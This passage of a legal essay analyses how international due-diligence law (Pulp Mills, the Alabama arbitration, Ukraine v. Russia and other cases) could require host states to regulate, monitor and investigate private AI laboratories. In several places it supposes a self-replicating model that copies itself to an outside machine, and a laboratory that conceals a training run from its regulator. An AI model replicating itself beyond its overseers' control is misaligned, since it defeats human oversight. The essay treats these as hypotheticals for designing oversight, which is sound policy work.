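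The law does not always require damage, however. The arbitrators in *Trail Smelter* discussed a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure obtained an injunction against a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia because it endangered Soleure's territory. The court later let the shooting resume after improvements, and said that Soleure could not demand the removal of every danger. In a later dispute over a road along the San Juan River, the ICJ rejected Nicaragua's claim for harm because, as Kenny notes, Nicaragua had not proved significant damage. Yet the court also held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building the road without first assessing the environmental risk, so a state can be in breach for taking too little care even when the other side cannot prove harm.

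The Prevention Articles rest on the same idea, and their reference to a low probability of disaster could cover an uncontrolled model. But according to the Commission's commentary, stockpiling weapons does not by itself entail that someone will use them in war, and the stockpile counts as a hazardous activity only because explosives may go off by accident. A host state could compare a dangerous model in secure storage to the stockpiled weapons. The accusing state would answer that a self-replicating system is more like the explosives, because it can cause harm without anyone deciding to use it. That answer seems right for a system that may act on its own, but less convincing for a model that is dangerous only if a criminal asks it for help.

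States also disagree about how early a state must act in cyberspace. In the positions that CCDCOE collects, Canada expects a state to stop cyber activities that are under way or imminent. Ireland's view of the duty includes prevention when the state knows of an identifiable risk that someone on its territory intends harmful activity. Norway takes a broad view of the duty but sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Under any of these views, it would be difficult to apply the duty to a model that may become dangerous in a future version.

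*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) offers another argument that states must act before harm occurs. It starts from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against a serious and perhaps irreversible threat. Experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but generally accept that it is above zero. The paper argues that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI now.

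Unlike the older cases, the argument directly addresses the absence of damage. Its main weakness is that each step is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. A state's obligations under the right to life primarily cover people within its jurisdiction, while the accusing state is concerned about people in its own territory. Oyarzábal observes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies to prevent violations abroad, so this obstacle may be shrinking. But even if the argument succeeds, it supports a duty to have some regulation of catastrophic risk, and a tribunal could not use it to determine whether one laboratory's model had crossed a particular threshold.

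### A developer spread over several states

Unlike a smelter, an AI developer may have its registered office in state A, its rented data centre in state B and its engineers in state C. The Prevention Articles define the state of origin as the one in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity is planned or carried out. State B qualifies because the training run takes place there, and state C probably does because the engineers plan it there. State A arguably qualifies because it has jurisdiction over the company. The Commission's commentary gives priority to territorial jurisdiction where different kinds of jurisdiction compete, so registration alone is the weakest of the three connections.

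Some of the cyber statements also emphasise where the machines are. The Netherlands considers that it may ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, wherever the attacker is. Norway similarly thinks it irrelevant whether the person responsible is in the territory or uses its infrastructure remotely. State B therefore could not dismiss the complaint because the developer is foreign. But State B may know very little about what the developer is doing, and Austria, among others, denies that states must monitor all digital infrastructure at all times.

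It seems best to treat all three as host states, each with a duty that matches its powers. State B can secure the computers and preserve the logs, state C can question the engineers, and state A may be able to order the directors to produce records kept elsewhere. Each government would answer for its own failure to act, so state B could not excuse its inaction by pointing to state A's better laws. This fits the general approach to diligence, which considers what a state knew and could control, but it is not yet a settled rule. Oyarzábal asked the Commission to consider whether diligence is essentially about territory and neighbours or about how states should behave more generally, and said that the first report had barely addressed the question.

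The accusing state should send its complaint to all three governments. If only one receives it, that government may correctly reply that the decisive evidence is elsewhere.

### What a treaty clause would change

States could remove most of these doubts by writing the duty into a few lines of treaty text, so that it no longer has to be inferred from case law. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model because it also covers private laboratories. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do, and to extend its criminal law to its own nationals abroad.

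A comparable AI clause might read: "Each party shall take all appropriate measures to prevent any person or company from developing a prohibited system on its territory or elsewhere under its jurisdiction or control, whether or not the system has caused harm." Kenny could hardly object to a duty of diligence based on this clause, since the treaty would supply the specific rule he requires. Because the clause would apply whether or not harm had occurred, it would answer the argument about damage and make the distinction between physical, digital and economic harm irrelevant. A further sentence could define jurisdiction to include the places where a company has its registered office, trains its models and employs the staff in charge.

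The drafters would need to state expressly that each party must stop private companies from developing prohibited systems. If the parties promised only not to develop such systems themselves, an accusing state would have to argue that the promise implies a duty to stop private companies as well. A tribunal might agree, because a ban that every private laboratory could ignore would achieve little. But the host state could reply that when parties want such a duty, they write it into the treaty, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

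Even with a well-drafted clause, states could still argue about what measures are appropriate and whether a given model is a prohibited system. The clause would also bind only the states that joined. If the United States stayed out, an accusation against a company that trains its models there with American staff would again have to rest on *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel*, whose reach is disputed.

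## What a state must know about the firms it regulates

A duty to take all appropriate measures does not specify what a government must do about a particular company. The fullest judicial answer, from a dispute over a pulp mill, is that the government must monitor the company as well as make rules for it. When someone makes an accusation about AI, a government that has monitored the developer will have records from before the complaint.

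### The mill at Fray Bentos

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, the two countries manage it through a joint commission called CARU. A country that plans works likely to affect the river must first inform CARU, which has 30 days to judge whether the works might significantly damage the other country. Unless CARU rules out such damage, the country planning the works must send the other its technical data and allow 180 days for a response.

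Uruguay licensed two pulp mills near the town of Fray Bentos without following these steps. A Spanish company abandoned the first project in 2006, and the Finnish company Botnia opened the second mill in November 2007. McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, notes that CARU received the file on the Spanish project 19 months after the company proposed it, when Uruguay had already licensed it. Uruguay sent CARU no documents about Botnia's mill before issuing the initial licence in February 2005.

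In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Uruguay had followed its own environmental decree, but a state cannot use domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The court found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the river. Argentina had asked for the mill to be dismantled and for compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture, but the court refused both and considered its declaration of the procedural breach a sufficient remedy. A state that can prove only a procedural breach in an AI case should probably also expect a declaration, not an order to delete the model.

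### What paragraph 197 requires

Article 41 of the 1975 treaty obliged each country to prevent pollution by adopting appropriate rules and measures. In paragraph 197 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice called this an obligation of due diligence and explained what it meant for public and private factories.

The state must first adopt appropriate rules. For Botnia's mill, Uruguay's rules were the conditions in the mill's licence and a national decree that limited discharges. The treaty also required each country's rules to conform to applicable international agreements and take account of guidelines from international technical bodies.

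A state must both adopt rules and enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance". A single bad reading does not put the state in breach. On one day in January 2008, the mill's waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of a group of chlorinated pollutants, more than twice the limit of 6. But the licence allowed the company to average its readings over a year, and the court had no convincing evidence of a lasting problem, so it did not find against Uruguay. Uruguay would have had a much harder case to defend if such readings had continued for months and its regulator had not responded.

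Paragraph 197 also requires administrative control over operators, which includes monitoring what they do. Uruguay's environmental agency, DINAMA, tested the river at 16 sites independently of Botnia. The agency began testing more than a year before the mill opened, so it could compare the water before and after. Botnia tested at four more sites and reported to the agency. The court added that Uruguay had to go on monitoring the mill after the judgment.

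DINAMA's records helped Uruguay in court. At the hearings, Argentina alleged that dissolved oxygen in the river had averaged 3.8 milligrams per litre since the mill opened, below CARU's minimum of 5.6. DINAMA's report gave an average of 9.4, and Argentina's own scientists had recorded normal levels. The International Court of Justice found the allegation unproven.

Argentina also complained that Uruguay had much better access to the evidence. The court disagreed, partly because Argentina had collected so much evidence from its own ten sampling sites. An accusing state in an AI case would have no comparable way to collect its own evidence, so the regulator's records would matter even more.

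### Assessing the risk in advance

An environmental impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects, done before the project begins. According to the International Court of Justice, so many states accept the practice that general international law may now require an assessment when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. A state that allowed such a project without an assessment would not have acted with due diligence. McIntyre considers this customary duty the real significance of the judgment, because it applies to all states, not only those with a treaty like the one on the River Uruguay.

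The court left each state to decide what the assessment contains, but the state must consider the project's size, nature and likely effects. After the assessment, the state must ensure continuous monitoring, where necessary, throughout the project's life.

DINAMA's 2005 study of Botnia's mill shows how an assessment can produce a condition that the regulator can check. DINAMA predicted that the mill would release 20 tonnes of phosphorus and 200 tonnes of nitrogen a year, roughly as much as the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. The river already contained too much phosphorus, so DINAMA recommended approval only if the company compensated for the increase. Botnia later made an agreement with the state water company on treating the town's waste water. The judges took this compensation into account when they found that the phosphorus did not put Uruguay in breach.

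### Private contractors on the seabed

A year later, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) applied the same standard to states that sponsor mining companies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it, and that state must ensure that the company obeys the rules. The chamber's unanimous advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), quoted paragraph 197 and described the sponsor's duty as a duty to make the best possible efforts.

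The chamber said that riskier activities require stricter diligence, so a state must take more care over extracting minerals than over looking for them. It added that the state must keep its measures under review, because they may become inadequate as scientific knowledge improves, and must act on plausible indications of risk even when the science is incomplete. By analogy, a regulator would have to supervise the training of a frontier model more closely than a customer-service chatbot, and could not keep using tests designed for much weaker models.

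The ITLOS chamber also said that a state could not supervise a company through a contract alone, because the convention requires laws, regulations and administrative measures. It added that outsiders would find it difficult to verify from public sources whether a state relying on a private agreement had met its obligations. A host state that had only a voluntary testing agreement with an AI laboratory would face much the same objection. But the chamber did not prescribe any particular form of inspection. It said that a state's measures "may include" mechanisms for active supervision, and left the choice to the state.

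The opinion also matters to countries that want to attract data centres. The chamber refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries, because mining companies could then move to whichever state had the lightest rules. But it accepted that the precautions required of a state may depend on its scientific and technical capability. A small country with a large data centre could therefore argue that it lacked the experts to test a model, but it would find it harder to explain why it had no rules at all.

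### The road along the San Juan River

By the end of 2010, Costa Rica had begun to build a road of nearly 160 kilometres, 108 of them beside the San Juan River on the border with Nicaragua. Nicaragua objected that Costa Rica had not assessed the environmental impact. Costa Rica's lawyers replied that officials had made a preliminary assessment when they decided to build and concluded that such a modest road posed no risk of significant harm.

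In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), which also covers the dispute over Costa Rica's road, the International Court of Justice accepted that a preliminary assessment is one way for a state to find out whether a full environmental impact assessment is necessary. Costa Rica had produced no evidence that anyone had made a preliminary assessment, so the judges evaluated the risk themselves, and began by rejecting the claim that the road was modest. They held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment but not its substantive environmental obligations. The studies it had later commissioned, including one in 2013, could not replace an assessment made before construction.

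Strictly, Costa Rica breached its duty by failing to carry out a full assessment, not by failing to carry out a preliminary one. But a dated preliminary assessment with sound reasons would have been its defence, and might have persuaded the judges that officials had considered the risk properly and did not need to go further. Without one, the court had only a lawyer's statement made years later.

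The judges disagreed about where the duty to assess comes from. Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* sets out two of their separate opinions. Judge Donoghue doubted that assessment is an independent customary rule and treated it as part of due diligence. In Donoghue's view, a state that fails to take care at the planning stage can be responsible even if no damage follows. Judge Dugard thought the rule was independent and feared that otherwise a state could wait to see whether harm occurred, then argue that it had never owed any diligence.

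Donoghue's view is probably more useful to an accusing state in an AI case. If assessment is part of being diligent, a state would have to assess risks wherever it owes diligence, and that could include AI. A separate rule about environmental impact would not obviously cover software. But Brunnée concludes that the court's position is unclear, so neither view is a safe basis for a claim.

### Records from before the accusation

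None of these decisions lists the documents a state must keep. But a government that monitors a factory for years will almost certainly produce measurements, letters or inspection reports. If a state claims to have supervised a company but has no record of doing so, a tribunal may reasonably conclude that it did not. The road case supports this reasoning, although no state in these three proceedings lost solely because it had no records on a private company.

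If a regulator has no records on a laboratory, this may show that the regulator never investigated it, but it cannot show what the laboratory did, such as training a self-replicating model. Drawing a conclusion from the absence of records is also not an adverse inference, because the state failed to make a record rather than withholding one.

A duty to monitor also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Brunnée cites the view that a state must find out what it needs to tell its neighbours, not just pass on what it already knows. A regulator that says it did not know what a laboratory was training may therefore be admitting that the state breached its duty to monitor.

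The cases suggest that a government is better off knowing about the firms it regulates, even if its own files could help an accuser. The data before the court in *Pulp Mills* included a reading at more than twice the discharge limit, and Uruguay still won on the substance. Costa Rica had no record of its preliminary assessment and lost on that issue.

### How far the standard extends

A host state would object that paragraph 197 interprets one article of one river treaty. McIntyre acknowledges that the court kept closely to that treaty, which might limit the judgment's wider importance. This objection has since weakened. The seabed chamber used the same standard under a different treaty. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution of the Institute of International Law, an association of international lawyers, restates the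 standard in very similar words, as a rule of general international law. But the resolution is not binding, and it covers only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace.

The road case has a different limitation because Costa Rica was building the road itself. The court said that the duty to assess rests on the state pursuing the activity, so a host state could argue that it is not pursuing a private company's training run. *Pulp Mills* is the better authority here, because the mill was private and the court still treated an assessment as part of Uruguay's own diligence. The Institute of International Law likewise requires an assessment before states undertake or permit a risky activity. The seabed opinion is slightly less helpful than it looks, because a state chooses to sponsor a mining company and certifies that it assumes responsibility,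 whereas no state formally sponsors an AI developer.

The most serious limitation is that all these authorities concern the environment. Under them, a host state would already have to ensure an assessment and monitor the discharge if a data centre's cooling system threatened significant harm to a river shared with another country. But they apply only by analogy to the AI model running in the data centre, unless a tribunal accepts a wider duty of prevention or states create one by treaty.

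### What an AI regulator's files would contain

If the standard covered AI models, the regulator's files would probably resemble DINAMA's. The table compares the two sets of files and gives the position under general international law.

| Record | Counterpart in the cases | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a data centre's cross-border pollution | Impact assessment of the mill | Required by existing law if there is a risk of significant harm |
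| Notice of a large training run before it starts | Botnia's licence application | Analogy |
| Results of tests for prohibited capabilities | Impact assessment of the mill | Analogy |
| Reports of serious incidents | Readings above a discharge limit | Analogy |
| Training logs that the developer must keep | Water data from before and after the mill opened | Analogy |
| Inspectors' notes and the regulator's own tests | DINAMA's sampling at 16 sites | Analogy |

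Some host states already require developers by statute to report part of this information. Such a statute does not by itself create a duty towards another country. But if the standard of vigilance in paragraph 197 applies, a government that never enforces its statute has failed to meet that standard, and the accusing state can use the statute to show the failure.

Training logs need more care than water samples because nobody can recreate a deleted log, while scientists can test a river again. To avoid exposing trade secrets, the regulator could leave the logs with the developer and order it to keep them for several years. The regulator would hold only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

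Suppose an accusing state alleges that a laboratory trained a prohibited system in March, and the regulator's register has no entry for that month. If the law required notice and the laboratory hid the run, the entry is missing because the laboratory deceived the regulator. The government would then have to explain what checks it made, such as comparing data centres' electricity use with the runs that developers had reported. If the laboratory sent a notice and nobody recorded or read it, the regulator is at fault. If no law required notice, the accusing state can argue that the host state had not adopted appropriate rules.

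## When an accusation obliges the host state to investigate

Even a careful regulator can miss a training run that a developer hides, so a host state may first hear of it from a foreign government. A vague complaint should not oblige the host state to search a laboratory, but the accusing state should not need conclusive proof either, because an investigation would then be unnecessary. No AI treaty sets a threshold for how much evidence is enough. The best guides are older disputes, over subjects such as warships, fishing and terrorist financing, in which governments received warnings about private people's activities.

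### Knowledge and capacity

Courts usually hold a state responsible for failing to stop someone else only if the state knew or should have known of the danger and could have done something about it. The International Court of Justice explained both conditions in paragraphs 430 and 431 of its 2007 *Genocide* judgment.

The court measured Serbia's capacity by its influence over the people likely to commit the crime. Srebrenica was outside Serbia, but Serbia's political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence over them than any other party to the Genocide Convention had. A host state is usually better placed to act than Serbia was, because the laboratory is on its territory and subject to its laws. The court also held that a state is not excused by proof that its best efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.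 A government that ignored a warning could not excuse itself by arguing that the laboratory would have wiped its logs anyway, or that the important records were in another country.

A state's duty to act begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, even if the harm is not certain. The evidence against Serbia included a foreign warning. On 14 July 1995 Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, told President Milošević in Belgrade that he was seriously concerned about Srebrenica, and pressed him to let in the UN refugee agency and have the Red Cross register prisoners. The court concluded from this warning, and from what Serbia's leaders already knew about the hatred between the two communities, that the risk must have been clear to them.

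An accusation about an AI laboratory would likewise prove that the host government had heard the allegation by a certain date. Whether the government then knew of a serious risk depends on how credible the accusation was and what its own officials already knew. Without a warning, knowledge is harder to prove, because the presence of a danger on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew about it. In *Corfu Channel*, the court had to infer Albania's knowledge of the minefield from the circumstances.

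Paragraph 431 also creates a serious difficulty for an accusing state, because it holds that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place, however careless the state was. If a tribunal applied the same rule to an AI red line, the accusing state would have to prove that the laboratory built the prohibited system as well as that the host state ignored its letter. Without an investigation by the host state, it would probably have lost its best chance of finding out whether the system was built. A separate duty to investigate avoids this problem, because the host state can breach it even if the allegation turns out to be false.

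### The warship at Birkenhead

The oldest well-documented example comes from the American Civil War. Britain was neutral, and its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 made it illegal to fit out a warship in Britain for use against a friendly state. Confederate agents nevertheless ordered ships from private British yards. The Office of the Historian's *Statement of facts relative to the Alabama* reproduces part of Britain's later defence, including the letters between the officials involved.

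On 24 June 1862 Earl Russell, the British foreign secretary, received a note from Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London. Adams warned that a powerful warship was almost ready to leave the Laird shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, to fight for the Confederacy. He asked Russell either to stop it or to establish that its purpose was harmless. Adams enclosed a letter from Thomas Dudley, the American consul in Liverpool, who reported that two Confederate officers and a foreman at the yard had said the ship was for the Confederacy.

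Russell referred the note to other departments the next day. The government's law officers advised that the ship plainly violated the Act if Adams was right, and that customs officials should find out whether he was. Those officials, who could enter the yard whenever they liked, confirmed that the vessel was a warship. The builders did not deny this but would not discuss its destination. The customs commissioners promised to keep a strict watch on the ship and said that Dudley should submit his evidence.

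Dudley sent a longer account on 9 July. He had checked a report that the ship was for Spain, and the Spanish embassy had denied it. But most of his informants had spoken in confidence and he would not name them. The customs solicitor dismissed the account as largely hearsay and warned that the collector of customs at Liverpool would have to pay damages and costs if he detained the ship and lost in court. On 21 July Dudley brought six sworn statements. In one, a sailor, William Passmore, said the captain who hired him had told him the ship was going to fight for the southern government. The customs lawyers still considered the evidence insufficient. Robert Collier, a barrister whom the Americans consulted, thought that customs had a duty to detain the ship and that the Act was otherwise "little better than a dead letter".

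The law officers reported on 29 July that the evidence made the ship's warlike purpose reasonably clear. The ship left Liverpool the same day, 35 days after Adams's note arrived. It took on its guns near the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or destroyed about 70 American vessels.

In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain and the United States agreed to arbitrate under rules written for the purpose. One rule required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop the fitting out of any vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" would fight a friendly power. According to DIPublico's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*, which reprints the 1872 decision, all five arbitrators found that Britain had failed in its duty over the *Alabama*. The British arbitrator gave his own reasons and refused to sign the award. The other four said that diligence must be in exact proportion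 to the risk. They found that, despite American warnings, Britain had taken no effective measures in time and had ordered the ship's detention too late.

Britain's plea that its law was too weak also failed. Russell wrote in October 1862 that the government could not go beyond the letter of the existing law (reprinted in *English Neutrality*, a pamphlet about the dispute). By December he was telling Adams that amendments might give the government more power to act. The four arbitrators held that Britain could not justify a lack of diligence by citing inadequate legal powers. A host state that has never given its regulator the power to demand training logs could expect the same answer, at least under a treaty that requires diligence.

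The tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for all its claims, but it did not hold Britain responsible for every Confederate ship. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant vessel, the *Sea King*, and became a warship near Madeira. The arbitrators found no fault in its departure and held Britain responsible only from the time the ship secretly recruited men in Melbourne. They excluded five other vessels for lack of evidence. A court in the Bahamas had cleared the *Florida*, but the tribunal still held Britain responsible for it. By analogy, a domestic regulator's decision to clear a laboratory would be useful evidence for the host state but would not settle whether the state was responsible.

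Dudley was in a similar position to a government that relies on a whistleblower inside an AI company. He had good sources he could not name, and the people with direct knowledge worked for the accused firm. The customs lawyers were probably right that much of his early material would have failed in an English court. But they were wrong to require the same evidence for a proper inquiry as for seizing a ship. They expected a foreign consul to prove what officials with access to the yard had failed to find out.

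The award is still weak authority for a general rule. Britain had agreed to apply the treaty's rules in this arbitration but denied that they were law in 1862, and Kenny notes that states never accepted the arbitrators' interpretation of due diligence. When governments codified naval neutrality at The Hague in 1907, they adopted a less demanding standard, requiring a neutral state to use "the means at its disposal". However, they kept the rule that the duty arises when the government has reason to believe that a ship is intended for war.

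### Reports about fishing boats

The law of the sea has a much clearer procedure. Under Article 94(6) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that has clear grounds to believe that another state is not properly controlling a ship under its flag may report the facts to that state. The flag state must then investigate and, if appropriate, correct the problem.

A group of West African states asked ITLOS what flag states must do when their vessels fish illegally in the group's waters. In its advisory opinion, ITLOS (2015) said that the duty to investigate also applies when a coastal state reports that particular vessels have fished illegally, and that the flag state must tell the reporting state what action it has taken. The tribunal inferred this duty to reply, which Article 94(6) does not mention.

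The opinion fits private AI developers well in one respect, because the flag state has a duty to investigate a fishing boat even though the boat is private and the state had no part in what it did. The tribunal stated that the boat's violations are not in themselves attributable to the flag state, which is liable only for its own lack of diligence.

The comparison with fishing is weaker on access to evidence. A coastal state can board a foreign fishing boat in its own waters, inspect the catch and arrest the crew, so it may have good evidence before it writes to the flag state. A state that accuses a foreign AI developer cannot enter and inspect a data centre in the host state. If an AI treaty copied the words "clear grounds", the host state might insist on a standard of evidence that the accusing state could rarely meet, so "reasonable grounds" would be safer wording.

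### Ukraine's information about financiers

*Ukraine v. Russia* is the most useful modern case for an accusing state because it concerned an accusation that one government sent to another about private people. Ukraine alleged that people in Russia were financing the armed groups that called themselves the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. Article 9(1) of the 1999 convention against terrorist financing applies when a state receives information that someone who has committed, or allegedly committed, the offence may be on its territory. The state must then take the measures necessary under its domestic law to investigate the facts in that information.

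In January 2024 the International Court of Justice (2024) held, by thirteen votes to two, that Russia had violated Article 9(1) by failing to investigate facts in information it had received from Ukraine. The court set a fairly low threshold. A state need not investigate unsubstantiated allegations, but the accusing state does not have to supply every detail, since an investigation is meant to find out what happened. Ukraine had sent diplomatic notes in 2014 that described the alleged financing and identified some of the people involved. Russia replied that it could not identify or trace several of them. The court found that Russia should at least have co-operated with Ukraine and told it what further information was needed.

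The court found this breach without finding that anyone had financed terrorism, which is the main difference from the duty to prevent genocide. Judge Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, whom Russia had chosen to sit in the case, argued in the *Separate opinion, partly concurring and partly dissenting, of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* (2024) that the majority had set the threshold too low, and that Russia could not have violated Article 9 when there was no terrorist financing. But if a duty to investigate depended on the result of the investigation, a state could avoid the duty by not investigating. The majority's view also better fits the wording of Article 9(1), which covers people who are only alleged to have committed the offence.

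Ukraine's victory was narrow. The court declared that Russia had breached the financing convention by failing to investigate, and that it still had to investigate sufficiently substantiated allegations, but it did not order compensation for that failure. It rejected Ukraine's other claims under the convention, partly because it interpreted "funds" as money and other financial resources. This excluded the supply of weapons, which was a large part of Ukraine's case. An accusing state in an AI case could fail for a similar reason if it described a model as dangerous without showing that it met the relevant treaty's definition of a prohibited system.

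### A disappearance in Honduras

Human rights law has the most detailed standards for a proper investigation. The leading case is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988). Manfredo Velásquez, a student, disappeared in September 1981, and the police and security forces denied detaining him. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights received a complaint and repeatedly asked Honduras for information. According to the copy of the judgment held by IHRDA, a human rights institute, Honduras did not reply, so the Commission presumed that the allegations were true.

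The court later held Honduras responsible and required it to pay compensation. It found that state agents had carried out the disappearance, but it also explained what a state owes when private people violate human rights. Even if the violation itself is not attributable to the state, the state can be responsible for failing to prevent it or respond to it properly. The investigation must be a serious attempt to find the truth, and the authorities must treat it as their own duty rather than wait for the victim's family to bring proof.

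The customs officials who dealt with Dudley did almost the opposite. The court also criticised Honduras for leaving the inquiry to the armed forces, who were themselves accused. A host state that forwarded an accusation to the laboratory and then adopted the laboratory's report as its own conclusion would be open to the same criticism. It could reasonably ask the laboratory for an account, but would need to check it against logs, witnesses or its own tests.

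The duty to investigate in *Velásquez Rodríguez* comes from the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects people within a state's jurisdiction, so the judgment does not give an accusing state a claim of its own. If another rule required the host state to investigate, the accusing state can still use the judgment to argue about the quality of the investigation.

### Requests and notices that do not bind

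Under Article 11 of the Prevention Articles, a state that has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity in another country may cause it significant harm can ask that country to assess the risk and notify it. The request must explain and document those grounds. If the other country thinks it has no duty to notify, it must say so within a reasonable time and explain and document its reasons. The requesting state can then demand consultations, during which it may ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity.

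Article 11 of the Prevention Articles does not expressly require an investigation, but a government could hardly give documented reasons for rejecting a request without making inquiries. The procedure also suits a model that has not yet harmed anyone, because it deals with the risk of harm. However, its legal force is doubtful, since the Prevention Articles are not a treaty and may not cover AI models.

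Norm 13(c), a voluntary UN norm from 2015, is closer to AI in subject. Under it, states should not knowingly allow harmful cyber activity. According to UNIDIR, a group of government experts explained in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge when it is "aware or has been notified in good faith". The state should then take appropriate, available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, though the experts did not expect it to monitor everything on its networks. They also said a state should acknowledge a notification, and that doing so does not mean it agrees with the contents. This makes it easier for a government to open an inquiry without appearing to accuse its own company.

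Norm 13(c) is voluntary, and it fits an attack in progress better than a completed training run. According to Moynihan's *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*, the experts expected a state to do what it reasonably can to end ongoing activity. The norm seems clearly relevant if a self-replicating model is spreading from a data centre. But a laboratory that trained such a model in March and then stored it could argue that there was no ongoing activity to end.

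### Whether there is a general rule

The table sets out what each precedent requires.

| Precedent | Support the allegation needs | Response required | Result | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* (1872) | Reasonable ground to believe that the ship is meant for war | Due diligence to stop it | Britain responsible | Treaty rules for one arbitration |
| *Genocide* (2007) | Awareness of a serious risk | All means reasonably available to prevent it | Serbia responsible | Genocide Convention |
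| Fisheries opinion (2015) | Clear grounds | Investigate, remedy if appropriate and inform the reporting state | Advice only | Law of the sea convention |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024) | A substantiated allegation, without full proof | Investigate the facts reported | Russia in breach | Terrorist financing convention |
| *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1988) | A violation of human rights that comes to the state's notice | A serious investigation by the state itself | Honduras responsible | American Convention on Human Rights |
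| Article 11 | Reasonable grounds, with a documented explanation | A documented reply, then consultations | No ruling | Commission text, not a treaty |
| Norm 13(c) | Awareness or notice in good faith | Reasonable steps within the state's capacity | No ruling | Voluntary norm |

In all the binding precedents, the duty to investigate comes from a specific treaty, which is a considerable obstacle to a general rule that all states must investigate every well-supported foreign accusation. Kenny would say these treaties illustrate his argument, since states wrote the duty down where they wanted it.

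The precedents do support the narrower conclusion that when a state already has a binding duty to prevent something, a credible warning makes inaction very hard to defend. In both the *Alabama* and *Genocide* cases, warnings helped to show that a government had not done enough. So if a red-line treaty required its parties to take all appropriate measures but did not mention investigations, an accusing state could reasonably argue that investigating a detailed accusation was one of those measures. The host state would have a good reply if no prohibited system turned out to exist, because the court in the *Genocide* case held that a state breaches the duty to prevent only if the event actually occurs.

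One more sentence in the treaty would deal with that reply: "A party that receives a documented allegation that a prohibited system is being developed within its jurisdiction shall promptly investigate it, whether or not the allegation proves correct." Until governments agree to a similar clause, an accusing state without a relevant treaty must rely on the disputed general duty of prevention and the political weight of norm 13(c).

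### What an accusation should contain

The precedents suggest that an accusation is harder for a host state to dismiss when it includes facts the state can check. In the case of the laboratory that may have trained a self-replicating system, a letter alleging only that the company "is developing dangerous AI" would probably create no duty to investigate under any of the precedents, because it contains no such facts.

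A better letter would name the company, the model if known, the data centre and the dates of the suspected training run. It would quote the treaty's definition of a prohibited system and explain how the system meets each part of it, to avoid the trouble Ukraine had with the word "funds". Details such as an internal project name or a server hall number would help, because an official could check them in an afternoon.

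The letter should also explain how the accusing state knows what it alleges. If a former engineer saw the model copy itself to an outside machine, the engineer's signed statement is much stronger evidence than an intelligence agency's summary, just as Passmore's statement was stronger than Dudley's account of what people had told him. Data-centre traffic records should come with times and, if the accusing state can safely give one, an explanation of how it obtained them. Where a witness fears retaliation, the accusing state could withhold the name at first and offer an interview under agreed protection. The letter should separate what the witness saw from what analysts inferred.

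Dudley's inquiry to the Spanish embassy is worth copying too. Odd traffic from a data centre may be an ordinary backup, and a host state will certainly suggest this. An accusation is harder to dismiss if the accusing state has already considered the innocent explanations and says why they do not fit. The accusing state should also disclose evidence against its own claim, since the host state's investigators will probably find it.

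Adams's note is a good example of how to make the request, because Adams asked for a specific result and let Russell choose how to reach it. In an AI case, the most urgent request is for an order to preserve the logs and the model, since the laboratory could delete both within minutes. In the same letter, the accusing state could then ask for tests of the model and interviews with named teams, and propose a date for a reply. It should send any new evidence at once.

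The host state can respond to the letter in stages, and it seems sensible to require stronger evidence for more burdensome steps. A preservation order burdens the company little, so the state should issue one in response to any specific and plausible allegation. Questioning staff and testing the model require firmer grounds, and a long suspension of the company's work requires more still. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, however, the *Alabama* arbitrators' view that diligence should be proportionate to risk supports acting earlier on the same evidence. If the host state finds the letter too vague, it should say what is missing, as the International Court of Justice expected of Russia.

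### Harassment and trade secrets

Governments that compete over AI could misuse a duty to investigate accusations. A state might accuse a rival's leading laboratory every few months to occupy its engineers, alarm its investors or learn how it trains its models. It would be reasonable to suspect such motives, since some of the states most likely to make accusations have leading developers of their own, as the United States did when it accused Chinese developers in September 2026.

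An accuser with a stake in the matter may still be right. The United States wanted the *Alabama* stopped because it was at war with the Confederacy, but its information was accurate. If a host state could reject accusations merely because they came from a competitor, it could reject nearly all the important ones. Good faith should therefore mean that the accusing government honestly believes the allegation and has not hidden evidence against it.

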